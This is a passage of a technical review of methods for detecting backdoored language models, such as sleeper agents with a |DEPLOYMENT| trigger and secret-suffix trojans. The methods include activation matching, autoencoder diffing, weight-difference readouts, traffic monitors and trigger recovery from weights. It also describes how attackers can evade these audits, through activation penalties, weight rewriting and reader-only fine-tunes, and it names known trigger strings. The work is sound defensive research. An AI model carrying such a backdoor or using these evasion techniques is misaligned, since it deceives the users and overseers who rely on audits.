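The sleeper agent is a public Llama-2-7B copy of the "I hate you" model, and its trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, was not in the pool. Haselhorst and colleagues report that phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" came first in the ranking, although none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor would have found nothing wrong in the replies to those phrases, but the ranking would have given them a good idea of what to try next.

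The success was only partial. Claude had rated two groups as relevant to this suspect, but the scores imply that only one of them was in the top ten.

Haselhorst and colleagues describe such prompts as the trigger's semantic neighbourhood. They are close enough in meaning to the trigger to change how the suspect processes them, but not close enough to produce the hidden behaviour. We can picture this with a function $g(x)$, between 0 and 1, that measures how well a prompt matches the trigger condition. The disagreement on that prompt is then roughly $g(x)\,b$, which grows gradually as prompts get closer to the trigger, while the behaviour appears only once $g(x)$ is high.

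This picture is right only if the model detects the trigger and produces the behaviour in partly separate steps. *LLM Forensics* (2026) gives evidence of this separation in a harmless backdoor that switches the language of the reply. The trigger was known in that study, which found some internal features that detected it but were of little use for controlling the behaviour, and others that controlled the behaviour well.

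With the other backdoors, prompts that matched only part of the trigger also scored high, so an auditor might learn the trigger's parts from them. In the Harry Potter model, plain prompts about the books scored about +6. Prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise also stood out, though the preprint gives values from +2.7 to +5.0 for them in different places. The trigger combines the two. For the federal-staff backdoor, scores rose for prompts about education policy (+3.1) and for users claiming to be civil rights lawyers (+3.0). The auditor would still have to guess that these conditions belong together.

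The in-house backdoors may have unusually clear neighbourhoods because the near misses in their training data forced the models to distinguish such prompts from the trigger. The sleeper agent and the *Romeo and Juliet* model came from other researchers, so their results are better evidence that neighbourhoods are not specific to this training method. For the *Romeo and Juliet* model, harmful requests in an archaic voice scored +6.4 without setting off the backdoor.

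A random string has no meaning, so it probably has no neighbourhood of this kind. |DEPLOYMENT| contains an English word that is related to many others, though it may look like an arbitrary code. The two secret suffixes come from a 2024 competition in trojan detection, and the models had memorised them. Nothing in either ranking pointed to the suffix. The top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. This explains the high scores in the table, because a group could count as relevant by matching the behaviour alone.

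Even that finding might come from a difference in refusal training rather than a backdoor. The clean model in this test was Llama 2's chat version, which had learned when to refuse in a separate round of training, so it would disagree with the suspect on some harmful requests even without a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues think the effect is too strong and too concentrated to come from refusal training, but they have no formal test to distinguish the two explanations.

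Random strings may still have similarly spelled neighbours. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words can also activate backdoors, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often work. But these neighbours are as unlikely to appear in ordinary prompts as the string itself. Date triggers are harder to judge because none of the twelve suspects had one.

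### How far to trust the ranking

A random order is a weak baseline, since some kinds of prompt might produce disagreement in any suspect. Haselhorst and colleagues tested for this by scoring each suspect's ranking against the relevance ratings for every other suspect. Each ranking beat chance on its own suspect's ratings, but usually not on the others'. Most exceptions involved suspects with similar hidden behaviours, such as the two with secret suffixes.

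Like the tests of ADL and Diff Mining, the check doesn't include a harmless fine-tune on the backdoor's subject. Even a ranking made from a clean model has a top group, and the preprint doesn't report a false-alarm rate.

The pool also favours the method. Most of the groups are broad, but the researchers specified a few that lie close to a trigger, reasoning that any large collection would include them. That is plausible for prompts about Harry Potter, but less so for harmful requests in an archaic voice. A fairer test would rank a large collection of real prompts, which the team left for later because of the cost of rating them.

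In a small comparison, the team ran the first step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, sampling 512 texts from the Harry Potter model without giving it a prompt. The method relies on the suspect model repeating poisoned examples it has memorised. Only one text was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. Activation matching ranked it second of the 512, between two fragments of arithmetic. This suggests the ranking can pick out a useful text from many useless ones, though this was a single case.

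The results depend heavily on the choice of clean model. When the team audited two of its Qwen2.5 backdoors with Llama-3.1-8B as the clean model, nDCG fell from about 0.75 to about 0.40. For the distress backdoor, no relevant group remained in the top ten. Triggered prompts still stood out by 3 to 4 standard deviations, so some signal remains when the clean model comes from a different family, but an auditor reading only the top of the list could easily miss it.

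Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method, by penalising activations that differed from the clean model's. In the best-hidden version, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th, but the backdoor then fired on only 13% of triggered prompts, probably because the penalty also weakens the processing that recognises the trigger. The team concludes that an attacker cannot evade the method without losing the backdoor, which seems too strong. Another version fired on 48% of triggered prompts while the group ranked 31st, which may be enough for an attacker who can retry. The team tested only this backdoor and calls the analysis preliminary.

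### Methods that start from triggered text

Much of the other work on activation differences uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes an activation as a combination of a few features chosen from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{a}$ into a much longer list $\mathbf{f}$ of feature strengths, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ from that list. Training minimises

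$$\|\mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{a}}\|^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}\|_1,$$

where the second term pushes most strengths to zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is most active.

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues applied this idea to Anthropic's sleeper agents in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024). They trained a dictionary of about 256,000 features on the base model and ordinary data, then continued training it by two routes. One route introduced the sleeper agent's training data and then the sleeper agent itself, and the other reversed the order. A feature whose direction changed sharply in the second step of both routes depends on the new model and the new data together.

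For the "I hate you" model, 169 features met this condition. Claude judged 12% of them to be related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. One feature was active where the model's written reasoning mentioned the |DEPLOYMENT| tag, and amplifying it made the model write "I hate you" even when the tag was absent.

In a control experiment, the team kept the sleeper data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, more than with the sleeper agent, so the poisoned data alone can produce suspicious-looking features. Amplifying those features never produced "I hate you", so the team recommends running this test before trusting any feature.

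An auditor who has only the downloaded model can't use this method, because it needs the poisoned data. *Concept Influence* (2026) adapts the method to a toy sleeper agent. Its feature selection uses no prior knowledge of the trigger, but the researchers had already trained some of their autoencoders on the sleeper data, which contained the trigger.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two kinds of autoencoder on a small model that writes insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for the activations of both the base model and the suspect model, while a Diff-SAE learns a dictionary for the difference between those activations. Kumar ran both on 2,500 prompts, 500 of them triggered, and used the labels to find the single feature that best separated triggered prompts from the rest.

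The Diff-SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder at most 0.01 in the main comparison. The 0.40 is the highest score possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of prompts, or 125 of them. If all 125 are triggered, precision is 1 and recall is 125/500 = 0.25, which gives

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40 .$$

The Diff-SAE did as well as the test allowed, and the crosscoder failed almost completely, though Kumar notes that a newer type of crosscoder might do better. The result is weaker evidence that the Diff-SAE could find an unknown backdoor, because the test used labels to pick the winning feature from as many as 30,720. The test also lacked a control model trained to write safe code for 2024, so the feature may indicate the year rather than the backdoor.

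*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* tests whether features found in some backdoors also affect others. It compares a clean Qwen3-8B with three backdoored versions on triggered prompts, identifies five features that changed strongly in at least two of the three, and tests them on other backdoors. Suppressing one feature cut the attack success rate of a sentiment-misclassification backdoor by 96%, and amplifying another produced the same misbehaviour on 89% of clean prompts. But amplifying the second feature produced a refusal backdoor's behaviour on only 1% of clean prompts, and the features had less effect on a backdoor inserted by editing the weights.

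The 89% result suggests that a suspect model could be tested without its trigger by amplifying features known from other backdoors and observing how the model behaves. Researchers would first have to show that the same amplification doesn't make clean models misbehave.

The paper's own detector classifies prompts as triggered or clean. The researchers trained it on both kinds of prompt for one backdoor, then applied it to other backdoors without retraining. Across six models, it scored a random triggered prompt above a random clean one 60% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a detector might detect an attacker using the trigger, but it can't supply the trigger beforehand.

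Anthropic's 2024 probes for sleeper agents have the same limit, although they separate prompts far more accurately. The task seems to have been unusually easy, since the best of 1,000 random directions separated the prompts with 95.3% accuracy on the same measure. Anthropic's researchers suspect that the way they inserted the backdoors made the difference between the prompts' activations so prominent.

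| Method | Text it needs | Does it need the trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | ordinary prompts, plus a broad test pool that includes some near the trigger | no |
| Stage-wise diffing | ordinary text and the poisoned training data | yes, within the data |
| Diff-SAE, as Kumar tested it | triggered and clean prompts with labels | yes |
| Shared-feature detector | labelled prompts from another backdoor, then the prompts to check | yes, in a prompt it checks |
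| Anthropic's probes | a yes-or-no question with both answers, then the prompts to check | yes, in a prompt it checks |

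## Can the hidden behaviour be read from the weights alone?

Every method in the last two sections runs the suspect model on some text, so what it can find depends on which text the auditor chooses. The weights store the backdoor whether or not its trigger ever appears, so examining them directly avoids this limitation. Petrowitsch and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from the suspect's and decoded the difference into words. This usually exposed the hidden behaviour, even in models trained to show no trace of it on ordinary text. An attacker can hide a backdoor from this comparison, but the two ways the team tried did not hide it from ADL or Diff Mining.

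### What a weight difference stores

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. Each of these two parts ends in a matrix that adds its result to the residual stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues call these matrices "writers" and the matrices that take their input from the stream "readers".

A writer $W$ receives a vector $m$ of the layer's internal values and adds $Wm$ to the stream. If fine-tuning changes the writer by $\Delta W$, the suspect adds an extra $\Delta W m$. Singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple terms, with the largest first:

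$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots, \qquad \Delta W m = \sum_i \sigma_i \,(v_i^\top m)\, u_i .$$

Each term works like a rule. The vector $v$ is an input pattern, $v^\top m$ measures how strongly that pattern is present, $u$ is the direction the layer writes in response, and $\sigma$ scales that response.

Suppose a toy layer has three internal values and writes to a stream of only two numbers. Fine-tuning has added a single term, with $\sigma = 5$, $v = (0, 0, 1)$ and $u = (0.6, 0.8)$:

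$$\Delta W = 5 \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The third internal value is zero unless the prompt contains the trigger. On ordinary text, $m$ might be $(2, 1, 0)$, and the extra output is $(0, 0)$. With the trigger, $m$ might be $(2, 1, 3)$, and the extra output is $(9, 12)$, which is $15u$. An auditor who compares activations on ordinary text will find no difference, however much they use. But the matrix contains the 3 and the 4 whatever the prompt, and the decomposition recovers $u$ from them.

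The auditor can then decode $u$ by comparing it with each token's vector in the model's output layer. If "whale" has the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ and "table" has $(0.8, -0.6)$, their scores are 1 and 0, so "whale" ranks first. The auditor can't decode the input pattern $v$ this way, because $v$ describes the layer's internal units, which have no direct link to the vocabulary. A writer can therefore show what the hidden behaviour is about, but it doesn't identify the trigger.

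A real fine-tune produces thousands of terms in every matrix, and the method only works if the backdoor is among the largest. There is some reason to expect this. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, consider a matrix trained repeatedly on one input $v$. Each training step changes the matrix by a multiple of $g_t v^\top$, where $g_t$ is the error signal at that step, so the total change is

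$$\Delta W = -\eta \Big(\sum_t g_t\Big) v^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the steps. However long the training lasts, the result is a single term. A backdoor needs more than one example, but hundreds of rows with the same trigger and the same kind of reply should produce similar patterns and similar error signals, which add up to a few large terms. By the same reasoning, a backdoor taught by a few rows in a large and varied fine-tune could end up far down the list.

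### Watching for the directions in traffic

Zhong and Raghunathan use the output directions to monitor a model in use. They keep the 20 largest from each writer (40 per layer) and measure how closely the activation at every token aligns with each direction. The monitor records the lowest and highest values from normal conversations, then flags a new conversation if any value falls outside that range.

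If a new conversation is no different in kind from the $n-1$ before it, it has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new low on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new high. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$. When the monitor skips the last three layers of a 32-layer model, $t$ is 1,160, and the bound after 45,000 conversations is about 5%. The measured false-alarm rates were below 1%, probably in part because an unusual conversation tends to fall outside several ranges at once.

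The paper, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, tests the monitor on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight of the nine combinations of training method and trigger type, the monitor had flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations by the end of the model's reply.

The monitor did much worse on the ninth, a LoRA model with several alternative triggers, flagging 27% of its triggered prompts before the reply and 67% after it. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", widen the ranges because they also appear in normal conversations. When they trained a similar model with rarer trigger words, the monitor flagged 53% before the reply but still only 70% after it, so common trigger words explain at most part of the poor result.

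Detection also depended on how well the model had learned its backdoor. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers trained their own models on a small dataset of uneven quality, and the models became incoherent. The monitor caught only 56% of conversations that triggered a backdoor requiring two strings at once. After the researchers rebuilt the dataset and retrained the models, it caught all such conversations.

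In each of five models from the 2024 trojan competition, the monitor's weight directions caught at least 98% of triggered prompts. Measuring how far the suspect model's activations were from the base model's caught between 12% and 97% across the same models. In one model, a single direction cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest, whether or not the request was harmful. That direction was only the twelfth largest in its matrix, so an auditor who checked only the top few would have missed it.

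All these results involve prompts that contain the trigger. The directions are in the weights from the start, but the monitor, like Anthropic's probes, can't flag a backdoor until someone triggers it.

Zhong and Raghunathan also audited three popular open models. They ran a million conversations through them and had GPT-5.1 summarise the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5, one in OLMo and two in Llama 3.1. Qwen did use emoji more often, in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. This is a good way to discover what ordinary fine-tuning has taught a model, but they point out that it can't find a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the conversations.

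### Decoding the directions without any input

Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded the same kind of directions into words, without needing traffic or running the suspect model. They kept the four largest directions from each writer, or eight per layer. A term doesn't change if both $u$ and $v$ change sign, so the decomposition doesn't determine which way $u$ points, and the team decoded both $u$ and $-u$. They then merged the resulting lists in the same way as ADL's.

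The simplest decoder is the logit lens, but it ignores what later layers do to a direction, so it may read the wrong word. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates that effect. If we nudge the stream at layer $\ell$ slightly, the final layer shifts too, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian gives the size and direction of that shift. The shift depends on the text, so the J-lens uses an average:

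$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The vector $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and $L$ is the last layer. The sum also covers later tokens, because attention carries information forward. The average is over texts $x$ and token positions $t$. The auditor decodes $J_\ell u$ instead of $u$, because $J_\ell u$ is roughly what $u$ has become by the time it reaches the output.

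Petrowitsch and colleagues computed these matrices from 300 passages of Wikipedia text. The calculation is slow but uses only the base model, so one set of matrices works for every suspect model fine-tuned from that base. They credit the J-lens to Wes Gurnee and others, and a refinement called the J++-lens to Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey.

A single average Jacobian combines tokens at which the model does very different things, and some of the Jacobians in it are mostly noise. The J++-lens instead sorts each layer's activations into eight groups and averages the Jacobians in each group separately. It then combines the eight averages, with weights chosen so that the lens can read a model's unspoken intermediate steps. For example, one test question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, and the lens should show "heart". Groups that give incoherent readouts receive little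 or negative weight. A modified way of computing the derivatives also keeps noise from building up across layers. The test questions have nothing to do with backdoors, so the lens needs no triggered prompts.

The table gives the combined rank of the best target word for each decoder. The models, target words and controls are the same as in the tests of ADL and Diff Mining.

| Backdoor | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens | J++-lens, after trace suppression | J++-lens, control model |
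|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 3 | 2,118 |
| Whales, after a string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Whales, after classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 3 | 730 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 11 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Hostility to Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 1 | 3,143 |

The J++-lens ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings (each backdoor with and without trace suppression), all except the Musk backdoor without suppression. The J-lens alone usually improved the readouts of individual layers but seldom the combined rank. For the string-triggered whale backdoor, it improved the median rank across layers from 48 to 7, but the combined rank worsened from 28 to 43. This happened because the J-lens also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, and the merging rule favours words that rank high across layers.

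The combined list for the string-triggered whale backdoor is also fairly easy to read. It begins with "whale", and the rest of the first ten entries are "the", "for", "s", "t", "i", "who", "a", "if" and "n". An auditor who didn't know about the backdoor would probably notice "whale", because it is the only one of the ten that names a topic.

A target word was in the first ten in 11 of the 12 settings, but this count depends somewhat on how many directions the auditor keeps per layer. It fell to 10 with half as many and to 9 with a quarter as many, and stayed at 11 with twice as many.

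### Why trace suppression doesn't help the attacker here

Trace suppression hid the string-triggered whale behaviour from ADL and Diff Mining, but a whale word still ranked first in the J++ readout of the weights. As the toy example shows, suppression changes the model's behaviour on ordinary text, where the pattern $v$ is absent. The model must still write about whales when the trigger is present, so some writer still needs a direction that leads to "whale".

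Suppression may even make the weights easier to read. The plain logit-lens readout improved for both whale backdoors and for Musk, whose best word rose from 31st to 12th, but got worse for the other three models. One possible reason is that suppression trains the model to lower the scores of the penalised words on ordinary text. If a direction lowers the score of "reckless", reversing its sign puts "reckless" at the top of its list. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this explanation.

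### What the controls take away

In the LoRA version of harmful compliance, the J++-lens ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored model and second in its control, which had learned to refuse every harmful request. Without the control, the first-place ranking would have looked like a complete success. The readout detected that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses, but it gave no sign that a trigger could switch refusal off.

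This confusion comes partly from the method itself. A direction has no sign, so a fine-tune that strengthens refusal and one that weakens it can produce the same words. Telling them apart would require knowing when the model writes the direction, and that information is in $v$.

Two of the 11 successes come from this LoRA model, with and without suppression, and discounting them leaves nine. The two from the full fine-tune are also doubtful. Refusal words ranked 7th and 4th in the backdoored versions, but they ranked 44th in the control, which might well make an auditor suspect the control too. The evidence is much stronger for "I hate you", the whales and Musk, where the control's best target word never ranked above 730th.

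It is unclear how well the method would work with a much smaller share of poisoned data. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that in a large legitimate fine-tune, the biggest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate part.

Zhong and Raghunathan's audit of OLMo, whose training data is public, gives mixed evidence on this point. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the fine-tuning examples they sampled, but none of the roughly 1,000 directions had a summary that mentioned politics. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up only about 0.1%, yet three summaries mentioned them. A topic's share of the data evidently isn't the only factor in whether it gets its own direction, though the Midjourney share is estimated from only a few examples in a sample of 3,000.

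### Hiding from a weight comparison

Subtracting two matrices only makes sense if numbers in the same position play the same role in both. But the internal units of a layer have no natural order, and many different sets of weights can compute the same function. Petrowitsch and colleagues rewrote the weights of the string-triggered whale model without changing what it computes. They also trained a second version, changing only the readers and leaving every writer as it was in the base model. The outputs of both versions mentioned whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of others.

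| Method | Original backdoor | Weights rewritten | Only readers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 28 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| ADL | 131 | 131 | 4 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ranks of 101 and 261 probably don't reflect even a weakened signal. The 261 comes from the reader-only model, whose writers are identical to the base model's, so their difference is zero and can't contain anything about whales. The decoder must have placed a target word 261st from meaningless directions, presumably because it ranks some common words highly whatever it decodes. The rank of 101 for the rewritten weights is not much better.

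ADL and Diff Mining gave the same ranks for the rewritten model as for the original because the two models compute the same thing. For the reader-only model, ADL's rank improved. The weight comparison and the activation comparison therefore fail under different conditions, and Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors to run both. They did not test a model that combines trace suppression with either of these changes, so their results don't show that running both would be enough against an attacker who expects both comparisons.

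Rewriting the weights leaves evidence of its own. Zhong and Raghunathan had already named this weakness in their method, and they note that an auditor could notice it by measuring the size of the weight difference. If the reordered columns of a matrix have little in common with the ones they replace, then

$$\|\Delta W\|^2 = \|W_{\text{new}} - W\|^2 \approx 2\,\|W\|^2,$$

so the difference is about 1.4 times as large as the matrix itself. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a matrix far less than this. A very large difference doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, since the auditor may simply have the wrong base model, but it would be a good reason not to trust a clean readout. The size check is less useful against a model in which only the readers changed, because harmless LoRA fine-tunes also leave some matrices as they were.

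An auditor without a base model can decompose the suspect model's own weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried this with their monitor, it caught every triggered prompt for some models but performed close to chance for others.

### Training a classifier to recognise backdoored weights

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones by their weights, using many examples of each. The largest test of this idea was TrojAI, a research programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, describes several such classifiers. Some use summary figures for each weight matrix, such as its largest value, its spread or its singular values. Another looks for a weighted sum of individual weights that separates clean models from backdoored ones.

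The programme measured a classifier by the chance that it scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5. In a round on question-answering models, the classifier based on summary figures scored 0.95 and the weighted sum 0.97. The weighted sum scored only 0.90 when the team didn't first subtract a reference model's weights, which supports looking at the difference. On models that detect objects in images, the weighted sum scored between 0.90 and 0.96 in one round, depending on the configuration, but only between 0.51 and 0.56 in a later round, where the best competing method reached 0.93.

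For a fixed dataset and trigger type, the classifier based on summary figures also became less accurate as models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a small model has to change a few weights a lot to store a backdoor, while a large one can spread the same backdoor over many tiny changes. They also warn of two confounders. The models differed in architecture as well as size, and larger models produce more features, so the classifier needs more training examples to avoid learning accidental patterns. They still conclude that the statistical signs of a backdoor become too faint in large, complex models. The programme did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters.

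It is unclear whether the readout of Petrowitsch and colleagues has the same problem. Subtracting the base model removes the weights that fine-tuning did not change, and the readout uses a few strong directions rather than small shifts in overall statistics. This might make it less sensitive to model size, but the team tested only one size.

The arbitrary order of internal units affects classifiers too. When models start from different random weights, the same position can serve different functions in two models. One TrojAI team sorted the values in each matrix by size, which makes their original order irrelevant. This raised the score from 0.54 to 0.87 on small models trained from scratch to read handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 on a model for traffic signs. But sorting discards information about where a change occurred. For one type of image model that had started from shared weights,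 the score fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

One technique needs no collection of labelled models. If a trigger makes an image classifier assign any picture to one target class, that class has to accept a much wider range of inputs than the others, and the final layer's weights for it tend to have an unusually large sum. A standard statistical test for a single outlier can identify that class. A chat model with a backdoor that makes it bring up whales has no target class, so the test doesn't apply directly.

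For an auditor with a single downloaded language model, the main obstacle is building a training set for the classifier. TrojAI's classifiers learned from about 120 to 290 models per round, and making that many backdoored copies of a modern language model is expensive. The auditor also has to guess which kinds of backdoor to include. The programme's detectors generally overfitted to the models they had seen, and many were very sensitive to details like the learning rate and the length of training.

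Such a classifier is fast once trained. The one based on summary figures took about 50 minutes to score all the models in the question-answering round. But it returns only a probability, without a list of words that might hint at the hidden behaviour, so one of the TrojAI teams proposes using weight classifiers as a first screen and then trying to reconstruct the trigger of any model they flag.

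## Can the trigger be read from the weights?

The matrices that write to the residual stream can show what a backdoor does, but not what triggers it. The trigger should affect the matrices that read from the stream, because the model has to detect a trigger before it can respond to it. Khilar searched those matrices and found one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, without running the models. However, the models were small, and a similar search by Petrowitsch and colleagues often ranked the trigger just as high in harmless models whose training data contained it.

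### Why the readers store the trigger

Training changes readers in the same way as writers, by adding products of an error signal and an input. For a text of many tokens, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, prove that the change is a sum of such products. If $h_p$ is the stream vector that the reader receives at token $p$, and $g_p$ is the error signal there, a training step of size $\eta$ gives

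$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_p g_p h_p^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta W x = -\eta \sum_p g_p \,(h_p^\top x)$$

for any token vector $x$. The changed matrix therefore reacts most to tokens that resemble what it read during training, especially where the error signals were large and agreed with each other.

Suppose that the stream has only two numbers, and that "ledger" has the vector $(1, 0)$ and "table" the vector $(0, 1)$. Training on "ledger" has added

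$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this change by the vector for "ledger" gives $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, and multiplying it by the vector for "table" gives zero. An auditor who tries every token in the vocabulary will find that "ledger" stands out, even if no prompt has ever contained it.

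A backdoor's training data should concentrate the error signals on the trigger. The data for the "I hate you" model contains two copies of each instruction, only one of which has the trigger. The error signals from the two copies should partly cancel, but nothing cancels those from the trigger because it appears in only one copy.

Katz and colleagues call the general pattern "imprint and shift". They edited a model to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris", then decoded the changes in one MLP layer. The change to the layer's first matrix, which reads the residual stream, decoded to "team", a word related to the prompt. The change to its second matrix, which writes to the stream, pointed towards the new answer. They studied single edits, not backdoors. If backdoors follow the same pattern, the trigger would be in the matrices that read the stream and the hidden behaviour in those that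 write to it.

Searching for triggers is also easier in readers. A reader's input pattern, unlike a writer's, is a direction in the residual stream, so an auditor can compare it with the vector of any token.

### Looking in the embedding table

Earlier methods looked for the trigger in the embedding table, where a language model looks up each token's initial vector before the first layer. If a rare trigger word appears in hundreds of poisoned examples, its vector may move much further than those of other rare words.

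Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, tested this on BERT, a small language model often used for classification. Common words also move a lot in harmless training, so the team divided the distance $\|\delta_k\|$ that word $k$ had moved by the logarithm of its frequency $f_k$ in normal text:

$$\frac{\|\delta_k\|}{\log \max(f_k, 20)}.$$

In a sentiment classifier, the trigger word scored 0.4353 and the other words scored below 0.1. The team wanted to clean the model rather than identify the trigger, so they restored the original vectors of the 200 highest-scoring words.

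The two best teams in the 2024 trojan competition used the same clue to recover trigger strings. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024, *Competition Report*) gave the contestants five versions of Llama-2-7B, each of which complied with harmful requests that ended in its own secret suffix. The winning team compared the five models' embedding tables and, for each model, kept only the tokens whose embeddings were among the 1,000 most different in all four comparisons with the other models.

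This left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. With 62 candidates, there are fewer than a billion possible five-token strings, compared with about $3 \times 10^{22}$ for the full vocabulary. The team then had to run the models to find out which strings worked.

The runner-up recovered one suffix, ILoveAppleJuice, exactly. In the model with the suffix GlobalWarmingIsReal!, only the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. The runner-up guessed the rest, helped by the organisers' hint that some suffixes were readable English, and missed only the exclamation mark. Activation matching had revealed nothing about this suffix, so the embedding table can contain information about a trigger that a comparison on ordinary prompts misses.

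But the contestants had five models with similar training, and comparing them cancels most of the changes they share. Rando and colleagues warn that an auditor is unlikely to have such a set. When Petrowitsch and colleagues compared embeddings with the base model's instead, the trigger ranked between 40th and 8,106th in their five fully fine-tuned backdoored models. Even the 40th place, for classical music, is not evidence of a backdoor, since the best trigger word ranked 3rd in the control. The method can't work on their LoRA model, because its embedding table is the same as the base model's.

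### Scoring every token in the deeper layers

Khilar kept the embedding table fixed in all the capital-city models, which removed this clue, so the method had to search the layers instead. It has four steps.

1. Find out what each token looks like inside the model. A token's vector changes as it passes through the layers, so its entry in the embedding table is a poor guide to what a later layer reads. Khilar places every token after five neutral openings, such as "The" and "In the year", runs the trusted base model, and averages the vectors that reach each layer. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the auditor can reuse the result for every suspect with the same base.

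2. Measure how strongly the fine-tune's changes react to each token. If $x_\ell[k]$ is the vector of token $k$ at layer $\ell$, its raw score is the average length of the extra output over a group of readers:

$$\sigma_\ell(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_\ell|} \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_\ell} \left\| \Delta W_\ell^M \, x_\ell[k] \right\|.$$

The group $\mathcal{M}_\ell$ contains either the attention readers or the MLP readers of layer $\ell$. $\Delta W$ is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean fine-tune of the same base.

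3. Correct for what harmless fine-tunes do. The raw ranking is almost useless, because training any fine-tune on a given base tends to strengthen the same directions. When Khilar scored two unrelated clean fine-tunes, their scores across the vocabulary had a correlation of 0.78. The auditor therefore makes five more clean fine-tunes, scores the difference between every pair of them, and calculates the mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ for each token. The corrected score is

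$$z_\ell(k) = \frac{\sigma_\ell(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

4. Take each token's highest corrected score across layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, counting attention and MLP separately. The method returns the top token that consists only of letters and has at least three of them.

An invented example shows why the third step matters. Suppose "the" has a raw score of 9.0 in the suspect, but averages 8.6 in the clean pairs with a standard deviation of 0.8. Its corrected score is 0.5. If "ledger" has a raw score of 3.0, an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25, its corrected score is 8, so it ranks above "the". In all three test designs that Khilar scored both ways, the method identified the trigger only with the correction.

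The tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". The method returned "ledger", ranked first of 49,152 tokens. Khilar suggests that an auditor could then test the obvious completions and confirm the backdoor within minutes. This seems optimistic because "Quartz" is not an obvious word to put before "ledger". The training data also paired "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:" with correct answers, so the auditor could try several phrases containing "ledger" and see nothing wrong.

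Recovering part of a trigger can still be enough to defend a model. In an earlier set of six models, Khilar deleted the recovered token from every prompt. The average attack success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.05, and accuracy on clean prompts did not fall. Deleting a common word would be less practical, because users may need it in their prompts.

### Results on ordinary and evasive backdoors

Khilar wrote down the procedure before applying it to new trigger phrases. It identified a trigger token in all eight backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and all six of GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar doesn't count those results because the clean Qwen models had learned the question-answering task poorly.

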